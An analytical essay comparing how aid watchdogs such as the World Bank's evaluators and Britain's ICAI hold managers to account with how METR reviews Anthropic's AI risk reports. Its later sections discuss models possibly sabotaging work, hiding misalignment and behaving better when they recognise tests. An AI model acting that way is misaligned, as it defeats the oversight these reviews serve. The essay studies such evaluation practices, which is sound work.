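Suppose the Independent Evaluation Group studies the World Bank's lending for maternal health and finds that many new clinics are half empty because mothers dislike how the midwives treat them. It recommends that future projects ask mothers about their care and act on the complaints. If the Bank's managers accept the recommendation in their management response, they list what they will do and then report their progress each year for about four years. A committee of the Board discusses the results.

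Until a reform in 2020, managers and evaluators each rated this progress on a five-point scale. "Substantial" meant that managers had done more than half of what they had promised, and "high" meant at least 90 percent. The table compares the two sets of ratings from the 2017 round. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Tracking Implementation through the Management Action Record* summarises the evaluators' ratings.

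| Recommendations rated | By managers | By evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial or better, first year | 59% | 30% |
| High or complete, fourth year | 88% | 52% |
| Complete, fourth year | 38% | 20% |

The managers' fourth-year figures cover only 32 recommendations, and the evaluators' cover only 44. The managers had probably stopped reporting on some of the others. Across all years, they ended the tracking of about 18 percent of recommendations before the evaluators thought the work was finished.

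*World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* (Edwards, 2018) describes the public argument that these figures caused. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, pointed out that the evaluators had rated more than 90 percent of the actions "substantial" or better, and disputed that this was bad news. But a plan can earn that rating when managers have done little more than half of it after four years. Georgieva had a stronger case when she complained that the evaluators made too many recommendations, since the Bank was working on 146 at once. Caroline Heider, who led the evaluators, replied that the managers had listed too many actions, and that this was the real excess.

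Even a rating of "complete" did not necessarily mean that managers had carried out the recommendation, because it measured progress against their own plan, which neither the Board nor the evaluators had to approve. In the clinic example, managers could accept the recommendation, promise a guidance note on patient satisfaction, publish it and earn the top rating, even if no project team read it.

Some real plans were not much better. After two evaluations on forestry and climate adaptation, managers promised ten new tools or pieces of guidance. Staff produced most of them, but project teams made little use of them. Managers also promised five workshops or training events, but four never took place. They promised to carry out three forestry projects with local participation, but all three were already running. Managers told the evaluators that they typically filled their plans with work they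 had already scheduled, which the Bank would have done without the evaluation.

Since the reform, the evaluators have rated progress towards the result they wanted. The highest rating, "change of direction", requires a meaningful change in behaviour that is likely to last. The Independent Evaluation Group (2024) tracked 77 recommendations in its 2024 round. Seventeen had reached the highest rating, 25 showed emerging evidence of change, and 35 showed limited progress or none. These results are better than they look, because 32 of the 77 were in their first year of tracking. Of the seven oldest, four had reached the highest rating.

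A recommendation can also leave the system because of its age, since each one comes up for retirement in its fifth year whether or not anything has changed. In 2024 managers proposed to retire one on urban crime and violence for this reason, although progress on it had stalled. The evaluators objected, and the managers agreed to keep reporting. Members of the Board's committee asked what happens to recommendations that expire without a change of direction. Managers replied that they still act on them, but they no longer have to show the committee evidence of this.

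The new ratings still rely mainly on evidence that the Bank's operational staff collect about their own follow-up. The evaluators also have an interest in good ratings, which suggest that people listen to their advice. In the latest round, which covered 72 recommendations, the Independent Evaluation Group (2025) asked the Bank to make clearer who is accountable for what. This is sensible because many recommendations need several departments to act together and stall when none takes the lead.

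Not all organisations have followed the World Bank. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects in developing countries, used to track the recommendations that its governing council endorsed. Since a reform in 2023, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office, it has tracked how far managers have carried out their own action plans. This is close to the standard the World Bank dropped, and it has the same weakness if managers write easy plans.

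### A reply within six weeks in Britain

Britain's Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI) is more independent of the people it evaluates. The government set it up in 2011 to scrutinise aid spending by every department. Three commissioners lead it, ten civil servants support them, and outside consultants do much of the research. ICAI agrees its programme with the International Development Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise aid. Unlike an AI developer in a voluntary review, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (the Foreign Office) cannot opt out.

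After ICAI publishes a review, the government has six weeks to publish its reply. The committee can then hold a hearing and question ministers, and ICAI later checks what the government has done. In October 2025, for example, ICAI reported that the British office for Sudan was badly short of staff and support, and one of its commissioners gave evidence to the committee the same month.

ICAI's *Annual report 2025-26* records that the government accepted 16 of the 18 recommendations in that year's reviews and partly accepted the other two. Some reviews had visible results. After a review of the £500 million Blue Planet Fund, which pays for marine conservation in developing countries, the government ended programmes that did too little to reduce poverty. But none of ICAI's performance indicators measures how many accepted recommendations the government has carried out.

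ICAI counts acceptance of its recommendations as a measure of its performance. This creates the danger Campbell saw in treating an indicator as a goal, because an evaluator can raise its acceptance rate by recommending what ministers already plan to do. There is no sign that ICAI does this, but a year without rejections would be consistent with it.

Partial acceptance can commit a government to even less. The International Development Committee's *UK Aid and Development Assistance in a Fracturing World* (2026) includes the government's reply to the committee's own recommendations. The MPs had asked for a clear description of what success would look like under the new aid policy, and by when. The government marked this "partially agree", cited some research behind the policy, and wrote that measurement was part of "ongoing discussions", but did not provide the description. The MPs can question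 and embarrass ministers but cannot make them carry out a recommendation.

### Governments that closed, cut or dismissed their evaluators

In January 2026 the committee questioned Jenny Chapman, the development minister, about the future of British aid, and she raised doubts about whether ICAI would continue. The government was cutting aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income and considering how to scrutinise what remained. Bond (2026), the network of British aid charities, warned of a real risk to transparency and accountability. According to Devex's *Ministerial rhetoric sparks fears over UK aid watchdog*, Chapman wrote to ICAI's chief commissioner that there was no decision or formal plan to close it.

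The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that a 2015 law requires independent evaluation of British aid. The law does not name ICAI, so ministers could have closed it and given the job to someone else. ICAI's *Government confirms continuing role for aid watchdog* (2026) reports that ministers decided in March to keep it but cut its funding. From April, its programme budget fell by 40 percent, and its budget for staff and running costs fell by more than 40 percent in real terms.

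Chapman defended the cut as proportionate to the cut in aid, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister of State for International Development & Africa* (2026). The proportions do match, since a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 is also 40 percent. ICAI had spent only £2.6 million of its approved £4 million the year before. It blamed delays on uncertainty about its future and on having to use the Foreign Office's systems, including for recruitment.

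The MPs were not persuaded. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence to the Foreign Secretary and the Duchy of Lancaster* (2026) summarises their complaint that ministers gave about two weeks' notice and did not consult ICAI on the staffing cuts. They feared that more misuse of funds would go undetected and that ICAI could not follow up its recommendations. The saving is also very small, since ICAI's entire spending in 2025–26 was less than 0.2 percent of the £1.4 billion a year that Britain plans to spend in the places with the greatest humanitarian need.

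Ministers have reduced what ICAI can examine, though nothing suggests they were punishing it for a particular report, and they had widened its remit the previous August. ICAI has dropped two planned reviews, although it has worked some of their themes into others (ICAI, 2026). It remains critical of the government, and warned in late November that Britain could lose the expertise its partners value most because of cuts to aid and staffing.

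Sweden went further in 2012, when it closed SADEV, an agency it had set up six years earlier to evaluate Swedish aid. The government argued that SADEV's work had not been useful enough to justify a separate agency. Critics worried about losing a body that could judge aid from outside the organisations that spent it. In 2013 the government created the Expert Group for Aid Studies (EBA), a committee of outside experts that chose its own topics and commissioned researchers to study them. The government would hardly have done this so soon if it had simply wanted less criticism. But ministers appointed the group's members and could close it as they had closed SADEV.

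Australia's Office of Development Effectiveness was closer to the people it evaluated, because it sat inside the foreign ministry, which had absorbed the country's aid agency in 2013. A committee with outside members oversaw its evaluations. In 2020 the ministry abolished both the office and the committee. No law protected the office, so the ministry could close it without anyone else's permission. It described the change as part of a reorganisation of the aid programme during the pandemic, and said that evaluation would continue elsewhere in the ministry. Aid researchers objected that the programme had lost its main source of independent criticism. The ministry may have sincerely expected evaluation to continue, but afterwards the evaluators worked within the ordinary management structure.

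America's inspectors general had much stronger protection on paper. They audit and investigate federal agencies from the inside, and the president appoints most of the senior ones with the Senate's consent. A law that Congress tightened in 2022 requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, with detailed, case-specific reasons.

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general with immediate effect. The dismissal emails cited "changing priorities". Trump called such dismissals common and said that some of the inspectors had not been doing their jobs. President Reagan had also dismissed all the inspectors general on taking office in 1981, and later rehired some, but the law did not then require 30 days' notice. Critics in both parties objected to the lack of notice. The Republican senator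 Charles Grassley said there might be good reasons for the dismissals, but that Congress needed to hear them.

The dismissal that looks most like retaliation came two weeks later. Paul Martin was the inspector general of USAID, the American aid agency, which the administration was dismantling. On 10 February his office reported that staff cuts and a funding freeze had left the agency largely unable to oversee $8.2 billion of unspent humanitarian aid. It also warned that $489 million of food was at risk of spoiling or being diverted. The White House dismissed Martin the next day and gave no public reason. Critics saw this as punishment for the report. The timing supports that view but doesn't prove it, because the administration had just dismissed many other inspectors who had not published anything similar.

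Eight of the inspectors dismissed in January sued. They asked for an emergency order but withdrew the request after the judge, Ana Reyes, criticised it. The government argued that Congress could not limit the president's constitutional power to remove them. In September 2025 Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but declined to reinstate the inspectors. She reasoned that the president could lawfully dismiss them again after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

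### Which protections held

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) try to protect their heads of evaluation from managers. Each head answers to the board, and only the board can remove them. A job notice from the Independent Evaluation Group, apparently for its head, offers a single six-year term and rules out any later job in the World Bank Group. Earlier heads could serve a second term, so the single term removes one more reason to be lenient.

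The World Bank's Inspection Panel, which investigates complaints from people who say a Bank project has harmed them, has similar rules. Its members serve one five-year term, and the Board can remove them only for cause. Former Bank staff must wait two years before joining. In a review, people inside and outside the Bank overwhelmingly named the single term as the most important protection of the panel's independence.

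Few of these rules have been seriously tested. The table shows what happened to each protection when somebody had a reason to get round it.

| Protection | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal by a board | World Bank | Held in a mild test in 2018, when Heider contradicted the chief executive in public |
| Single fixed term, no later job | World Bank, IMF | No publicly known attempt to remove a head early |
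| Notice and reasons before dismissal | United States | Failed in 2025, and a court victory did not restore the jobs |
| Legal duty to evaluate aid independently | Britain | Held in 2026, though ministers could have replaced ICAI |
| Budget of its own | Britain | Failed in 2026, because the Foreign Office controls its size |
| Outside review of the evaluator | Britain | Held in 2020, when a review favoured keeping ICAI |

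The World Bank's rules may look strong partly because nobody has seriously challenged them. Its Board represents many governments, so no single minister can abolish the evaluation unit the way Australia's foreign ministry abolished its own.

The bar on later jobs does not rule out a second job at the same time. In July 2026 the Board made Sabine Bernabè, the current head of evaluation, acting head of the Bank's Dispute Resolution Service too (World Bank, 2026). The service helps communities and borrowers settle complaints about Bank projects. Because the Board chose Bernabè and the post is temporary, managers gained no obvious way to influence the evaluators. Still, the evaluation unit could hardly evaluate the service independently while its head was running it.

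Outside reviews can help or harm an evaluator. The British government's 2020 review of ICAI, under Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab, had caused alarm about ICAI's future. Devex's *UK aid watchdog ICAI must continue its work says foreign secretary* reports that the review found ICAI provided strong external scrutiny. That finding made closing ICAI harder to justify, and an unfavourable one would have given ministers a respectable reason to do it. It therefore matters who does the reviewing. Outside panels reviewed the IMF's evaluation office in 2006, 2013 and 2018, whereas the Foreign Office's own auditors carry out ICAI's internal audit.

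Funding is the weakest point in the British arrangement. The World Bank's evaluators submit their work programme and budget to the Board, so managers who dislike a report cannot cut their funds directly. ICAI reports to Parliament but gets its money from the Foreign Office, and control over a budget can influence what evaluators recommend even if nobody cuts it. Parliament could remove that pressure by setting ICAI's budget itself, for several years at a time.

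## What have outside reviewers found in AI developers' risk reports?

Outside reviews of AI risk reports have so far depended on the developer's consent, unlike the reviews by Britain's aid watchdog. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. The fullest record comes from METR, which has published five reviews of Anthropic's reports with the company's cooperation.

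METR judges a report's conclusion separately from the argument for it, because a developer can be right that a risk is low without having shown it. In these five reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions about catastrophic risk but was much less satisfied with some of the arguments for them.

| Review | Subject | Is the conclusion right? | Does the report support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes, the risk is very low | Mostly |
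| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Yes, very low but not negligible | Partly, since several subclaims are weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Yes, very low | No |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Yes, low | METR questioned the methodology |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Yes, low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold | The public wording was less informative than it could have been |

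### Ten weeks of revision

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe by sabotaging the work people gave it.

METR picked out 16 claims from the report, agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. For each claim it also asked whether Anthropic had given enough information and whether the reasoning was sound. It had significant objections on five claims, but labelled none of these objections "critical", meaning serious enough to make it reject the main conclusion.

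Some of the objections were about evidence that had little bearing on the conclusion. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complicated plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still be capable. METR also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what finding would overturn the conclusion. Reed and colleagues had a similar complaint about system cards.

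METR's most useful contribution came from asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions behind its argument. One concerned the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, which Anthropic used as evidence about the model's intentions. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody could have caught this by reading the draft, and Anthropic might not have noticed it without the question. METR also tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees, but had done only one interview when it published.

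Anthropic and METR both revised their texts between August and October. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier issues. The fixes improved the report, but readers cannot tell how good it was before the review because they cannot compare the first draft with the last. METR's appendix describes a few of the changes.

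### A survey of 16 employees

The harshest verdict is in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). That section of Anthropic's February 2026 report covers the risk that AI models might take over research and development and speed up dangerous technology, including AI itself.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so was not close to automating AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

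Anthropic could once test the first part of this argument automatically, but Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the tests that they no longer ruled anything out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

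If all 16 employees had privately put the chance that the model met the threshold at 40 percent, they would all have ticked "less than 50 percent", and Anthropic could have reported accurately that nobody thought it did. But 40 percent is far from "very low". A bigger survey would not have solved this, because a thousand people who put the chance at 40 percent would also have ticked "less than 50 percent". METR therefore treated the small sample as a minor issue and the coarse answers as a significant one.

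The first answers were also less reassuring than the published summary. Eleven employees chose "unlikely" and five chose something else. Anthropic then contacted those five, and explained in its system card for Opus 4.6 that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the risk report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," but did not mention that five had first answered differently.

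Checking odd answers is reasonable, but Anthropic checked only those that implied more risk. Suppose two people who think the model is far from the threshold tick a worrying answer by mistake, and two who think it is close tick a reassuring one by mistake. Following up only the worrying answers corrects just the first two mistakes, so the result looks safer than the group's real opinion, even if nobody is pressured. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

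One of the five never directly answered the question a second time. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought an accurate summary would say that one participant had not directly answered and the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50 percent. The correction changes only one answer in 16, but it calls the word "none" into question, and the person who didn't answer had given a worrying first reply.

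Anthropic's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for the next level of danger and safeguards, and its opening line described their answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both problems minor, but an employee with no firm opinion could easily see which answer the company expected.

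METR also doubts that people can judge such things well, even when the question is carefully worded. In its own randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had actually taken 19 percent longer. If people at Anthropic overrated AI in the same way, the survey would have made the model look more dangerous than it was. The trial is therefore a reason to distrust the survey, but not to assume that it understated the risk.

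METR recommended that Anthropic's staff survey offer an answer such as "less than 1 percent" or let people write any percentage. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more staff, use neutral wording, and say how long each person had worked with the model. METR also suggested tracking signs of faster progress directly, such as the efficiency of the company's algorithms.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had not explained why AI research would be the first field to become dangerous, though METR thought it probably would be. A model could also speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers, if it wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. METR was "uncertain" whether Anthropic's evidence about full automation was enough to call the risk low.

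### Evidence from after the release

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. According to METR's summary of both versions of the review, it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. But METR had since run its own tests of the model, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

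METR did not call any of the survey's flaws "critical". It wrote that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and would have used that label if the answers had not been good enough. The label therefore depends on whether METR still believes the conclusion, and METR may not apply it to a bad argument for something that turns out to be true.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, so they could have missed more. This review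 also relied on later events, as METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Months of uneventful use are good evidence about the risk from Opus 4.6. But Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model, and it never gets it for models that only its staff use. A risk report has to justify a decision when it is made, so METR's agreement with the conclusion shows that the decision turned out well, but not whether Anthropic had good enough reasons for it.

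The review came too late to influence the release. METR began work in March and sent Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April. Neither the report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

### Why METR publishes two reviews

METR wrote two versions of its May review, one of the report as Anthropic had written it and one that assumed corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. It had also written two versions in March, reviewing the sabotage report as it stood on 11 February and on 3 March. In both cases METR recommends the review of the original, and it promised a further update if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinion.

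The two May reviews show why this is useful. In the original, METR had a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence because of the missing answer. In the updated version it had none, although an appendix explains what changed. METR also dropped a smaller complaint. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic left that word out of the risk report, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

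Readers deciding how worried to be about Opus 4.6 need the updated review, but those judging whether Anthropic reports candidly need the original, which covers what the company wrote before an outsider pointed out the mistakes. METR's single review in October 2025 could serve well only readers who wanted to judge the risk. The World Bank serves both kinds of reader by publishing both its staff's own completion report and the evaluators' assessment of it.

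If a report is reviewed only after publication, people may rely on a mistake for months before anyone corrects it. A developer could avoid this by sending the reviewer a draft before publication. It could then publish that draft, or a list of the changes, beside the final text. This would be somewhat embarrassing, which is perhaps why developers usually correct drafts quietly.

### Two reviews of the August report

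METR's first review of Anthropic's August 2026 report covers the chapter on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but changed no conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, concluded that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

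Reviewers who have only the text can check whether a report's reasons support its conclusions. In this chapter, for example, Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It gives four reasons, based on earlier models, on experiments with deliberately bad training, on how it trained the current models and on its tests of them. Each reason leads to a weaker conclusion than the overall claim. Anthropic concludes from two of them that such misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

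Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such misalignment starts at 50 percent and that each reason divides the odds by three. Four independent reasons would reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a chance of about 1 percent. But if all four had the same weakness, such as relying on tests that the models recognise, together they would be worth little more than one reason, which would leave the chance at about 25 percent. The real reasons probably overlap somewhat, because Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably rests partly on similar tests. A reviewer therefore has to check how much the reasons overlap as well as whether each is sound.

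For its November review, METR had far more than the risk report's text. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of its training runs and time with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR published the review alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

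METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. Anthropic had said those models had not crossed an early warning threshold, but METR thought they plausibly had.

Anthropic had revised this threshold since February. A company now meets it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The revision partly addresses METR's objection in May that ruling out full automation did not rule out a dangerous acceleration.

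The disagreement was over a very small difference in numbers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

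If the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3 and errors in either direction are equally likely, there is about a 46 percent chance that the true figure exceeds 2. That standard error is roughly in line with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that Brinsa reports for METR's main estimate in October. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower the chance somewhat. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair best guess, but it had a substantial chance of being wrong.

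Anthropic did express some doubt in the public report, writing that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. But a reader could take that to mean the company had gone from very sure to fairly sure. Anthropic may have had good reason to keep its exact estimate from competitors. It could still have told the public what it told its private readers, that it might already have crossed the threshold.

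Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's position. Cotra reports that in early November the company said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Part of the dispute is about how sure a developer should be before it declares a threshold crossed. If it waits until it is confident, the warning comes late. Declaring a crossing whenever one is plausible will sometimes cause false alarms, and people may stop paying attention. A developer can avoid much of this problem by publishing its estimate of the probability that the threshold has been crossed, so that readers can apply their own standard.

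### Reviews of other developers

METR also works with other developers, but mostly by testing their models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR evaluated the model and had OpenAI answer a checklist of assumptions like the one METR later gave Anthropic. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. In 2026, METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

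OpenAI came closer to Anthropic's practice in 2025, when it prepared gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. It asked METR and other outside experts to criticise its method for estimating how much harm people could do by retraining the model, and published which of their recommendations it had and had not adopted. The experts reviewed how OpenAI planned to measure one kind of danger, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic cover a whole argument about risk.

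Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). xAI did not take part. The report gives METR's own assessment of the risk, so it does not show whether each company describes that risk candidly in its own documents.

Most of METR's published criticism of developers' risk arguments is about Anthropic, largely because Anthropic has let METR review so many of them. Someone who only counted objections would wrongly conclude that Anthropic argues worse than its rivals, the same mistake people could make with Chicago's improved theft records. Rival companies can see this too, and may decide that inviting a reviewer would bring them bad publicity.

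Readers can reduce that incentive by treating a report that no outsider has examined as unchecked, instead of giving it credit for having no known mistakes. METR learned of the missing answer in Anthropic's survey only because Anthropic disclosed it. If other developers rely on similar surveys, there is no reason to assume they count the answers more carefully.

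## Who decides what the public may read?

Outside reviewers may not be allowed to share what they learn inside an AI company. METR's agreement with each developer determines what it may publish, and the terms have improved a lot since its first tests in 2023. Developers have mostly given up the power to block METR's conclusions, but they still decide how much of the evidence readers see.

### From silence to redaction

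METR ran its earliest tests, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to tell outsiders what it had found, and in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* it asked people not to call the work an audit.

Later agreements let METR publish certain evaluations if the company approved the text first. OpenAI had that power over METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what was redacted: details of the checklist of assumptions that OpenAI had answered, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. But a company with a veto rarely needs to use it, because evaluators who know that a lawyer must approve every sentence may leave out the ones they expect the lawyer to reject.

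Companies had no such veto over the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR's assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and shared a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company chose which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor edits in response.

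The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined, read a damning private report about itself and left, the public report would have looked the same.

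For its work at Anthropic that autumn, METR got better terms, under which it could disclose redactions and say whether they mattered.

| METR's work | Who controlled the conclusions? | What could the company do? | What did METR tell readers about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | METR, but it had no right to publish them | Keep everything secret | It had no right to disclose its findings |
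| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR, subject to OpenAI's approval | Refuse to approve the text | Sato listed them, and METR said they had not affected its conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR | Remove its own non-public information, or withdraw silently | METR noted those it considered highly relevant |
| Assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | METR | Remove any non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |

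Anthropic has kept a similar power in a newer arrangement, under which it brought six METR employees into its offices in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR can avoid these restrictions by working without the developer. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. Nobody can redact a report like that, but METR has to write it without the internal records a developer could share.

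A developer can also keep evidence from readers by leaving it out of a report, which is harder to notice than a redaction. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found no redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. But Anthropic had relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring and on the staff survey, and had published only summaries of them. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. For the separate sabotage report, by contrast, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and METR described in its March 2026 review what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

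### What METR chose to leave out

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR admits that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected what it wrote. It set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. Companies removed some interesting supporting details, and METR did not mention these removals in the text. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. It left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

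Any careful editor cuts claims that are both weak and irrelevant, but cutting criticism more strictly than praise can mislead readers. Suppose a draft contains five marginal compliments and five marginal criticisms, and the evaluator removes three of the criticisms. Every remaining sentence may be true, but the company looks better than it did in the draft. Anthropic's staff survey had a similar flaw, because the company followed up on only the worrying answers. METR does not say whether it removed weak compliments too.

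METR's reluctance to compare companies also has drawbacks. A comparison would help a regulator with few inspectors decide which of the four companies most needed a visit, and it would give a company that looked worse than its rivals a reason to improve. But METR needed all four to take part, and a ranking might have driven the lowest-ranked company to use its option to withdraw silently.

Readers know about these compromises only because METR disclosed them, which is a good example of candour. One commenter on the report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That may be less true now that six developers have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but a developer that dislikes METR's terms can still hire someone else.

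### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the clearest test so far of what happens when an evaluator gets deep access but the developer controls the evidence. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and had data on headcount, AI use, test scores and computing power.

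Anthropic shared forecasts with METR of how a future model would perform. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR received more access than it expected. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the model succeeded. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI.

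METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic's redactions covered most of the best evidence for them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, in that table and in notes elsewhere in the text. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

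The effect is easiest to see in the evidence that remained. On METR's main public measure, an index that combines scores from many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

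A careful reader of those numbers could defend an estimate of 1.4. METR settled on about 2, partly because of redacted evidence. It warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A second opinion is especially valuable when the evidence is this ambiguous, but hardly anyone outside the company can give one. Brinsa reports that METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

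The redactions also cover the important question of whether AI research will keep accelerating. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A reader who suspects that a chip shortage will soon slow research therefore cannot find out why METR disagreed.

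There is little sign that Anthropic used its redaction right to make METR's conclusion more reassuring, since the published conclusion is alarming and Anthropic broadly agrees with it. But Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may be pleased to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. Letting METR publish this finding is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's candour than disclosing the gap in its bioweapon classifiers, which could only embarrass the company.

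### A parliamentary committee asks for the rest

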